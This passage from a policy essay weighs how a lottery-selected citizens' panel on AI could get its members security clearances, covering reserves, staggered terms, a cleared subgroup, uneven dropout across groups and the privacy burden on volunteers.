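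People who already hold clearances can also face delays. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors have complained that an open alert from continuous vetting can halt an employee's move to a new program, and that DCSA gives no reliable timeline for resolving it. The pool's staff would need to deal with alerts as they arose, so that open alerts don't delay the panel in an emergency.

A standing panel might be filled more cheaply by adapting East Belgium's design, in which some members of each assembly of around 30 later join the Council. An American version could begin vetting all members on the day an assembly was drawn, let them work on unclassified questions in the meantime, and a year later draw eight panelists from those who had been cleared. Even at p = 0.6, about 18 of 30 members would be eligible. They would already have learned about AI, and would know whether they enjoyed the work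 before accepting a long term.

#### Staggered terms

If the panel replaced eight members at a time, a bad year would leave at most eight seats empty. The other 16 members could keep working, or stay a few extra months until their successors were cleared. To be 95% sure of filling eight seats, the organizers would have to vet 12 people if each had an 85% chance of being cleared, or 19 if each had a 60% chance. The first panel would still need 24 clearances at once, unless Congress let it grow by eight members a year.

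#### Secret clearances and statutory priority

Choosing a Secret clearance instead of Top Secret saves about six weeks for contractors and nine weeks government-wide. That could matter to a panel drawn six months ahead, but it would be unnecessary with a year's notice and too little to help with only a month's. A Secret clearance would also keep members from seeing much of the intelligence about foreign AI programs, which is one of the main reasons to clear them.

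A law giving panelists priority would barely delay other applicants, but it would be hard to enforce. GAO found that agencies had missed their timeliness goals for nearly every phase of the clearance process. The 9/11 Commission's experience suggests that priority works when the White House supports it, and a panel critical of the administration couldn't count on that support. Priority is still worth having, as long as the panel's start date doesn't depend on it.

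#### A cleared subgroup

If only six of the 24 members needed clearances, the panel would hardly need reserves. Even if each member had only a 40% chance of clearing in time (p = 0.4), there would be a 96% chance that at least six of the 24 would. Those six could read the secret evidence and tell the others whether the government's unclassified summaries were fair.

But six people represent the public much less well than 24. A community that makes up a fifth of the population has about a 26% chance of being absent from a random group of six, compared with about 0.5% for a group of 24. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) builds on the idea that an assembly should reach roughly the decision the whole population would reach if everyone deliberated. Six people are unlikely to do that on a contested question, so they should check facts for the full panel and leave the decisions to it. As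 more members are cleared, the group could rotate so that the same six don't become the panel's permanent experts on secret evidence.

The organizers of a standing panel would do best to draw eight new members a year in advance and vet at least 12 people for those seats. A cleared subgroup would be a useful backup if a shutdown or backlog delayed the other members' clearances. Interim access could help too, but the panel should not depend on it.

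### Who is lost along the way

All these calculations treat cleared people as interchangeable. Critics can object that vetting would remove some kinds of people more often than others, so a panel could fill every seat on time and still fail at its purpose.

Ordinary assemblies already lose some groups more than others. Assos and colleagues examined records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among the young, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little schooling or insecure housing. Likely reasons include missed childcare, sudden shifts at work and transport trouble, which are harder to overcome with little money. Vetting would probably add to these losses, because frequent moves, unpaid bills and relatives abroad tend to slow a case.

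Organizers can reply that no assembly begins with a random sample anyway. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) notes that the volunteers are usually highly self-selected, and organizers correct for this with quotas for characteristics such as age, education and political views. They can also correct for losses during vetting by starting with more people from the groups likely to lose the most. Suppose six seats should go to naturalized immigrants, whose p is 0.7 because their cases take longer. The organizers would have to vet 12 of them to be 95% sure of filling those seats, compared with 8 from a group whose p was 0.9.

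Assos and colleagues developed a more precise version of this method, which uses data from past assemblies to estimate each person's chance of dropping out, then chooses the set of alternates that should best restore the quotas. On real data, it gave better representation with fewer alternates than the usual rules of thumb. The organizers of a new AI panel would have no past data on vetting, though, so their first estimates would be guesses. Gambhir and colleagues designed their method to work with poor estimates and with people who drop out together. They also found that preparing for errors much larger than the real ones tended to give worse results than preparing too little, so the organizers should not plan every draw around the worst case.

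Quotas answer only part of the objection. They can restore the number of immigrants on the panel, but an immigrant with no close family overseas might take the place of one whose parents live in China. A 25-year-old with savings could replace one with three debts in collection. The panel would meet its quotas and still lack some of the experience that the lottery was meant to bring in. More detailed quotas would help a little, but a panel of 24 is too small to meet many of them. Letting people without clearances keep their seats and vote on unclassified questions would preserve more of that experience, which is a good reason to prefer a cleared subgroup to a rule that every member must be cleared.

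### The burden on volunteers

Vetting reserves makes the panel more reliable, but it requires more people to give up their privacy. At p = 0.6, the organizers would vet 49 people for 24 seats, so 25 people would list their homes, debts and foreign relatives and never serve. Some of the information would be about people who had not volunteered, such as the nurse's husband and her mother-in-law in Bogotá.

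Those who were cleared would then be subject to continuous vetting. About 984,000 contractor employees already are, according to ClearanceJobs, but they accepted it as part of a career. Their representatives complained that the government sometimes contacts employees directly about an alert and involves the company's security officer only later. A panelist or reserve who received such a call might not know who was asking or why. The panel should give each panelist and reserve a named staff member to contact, and pay for independent advice if an alert became serious.

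Assembly organizers usually pay their participants, and the panel should pay reserves too, including for the hours they spend on forms and interviews. It should tell them how long the monitoring could last before they apply, and let them leave the pool at any time. Reserves should sign the secrecy agreement only when they are about to see classified information, because it binds them for life and those who never join the panel won't have seen anything classified.
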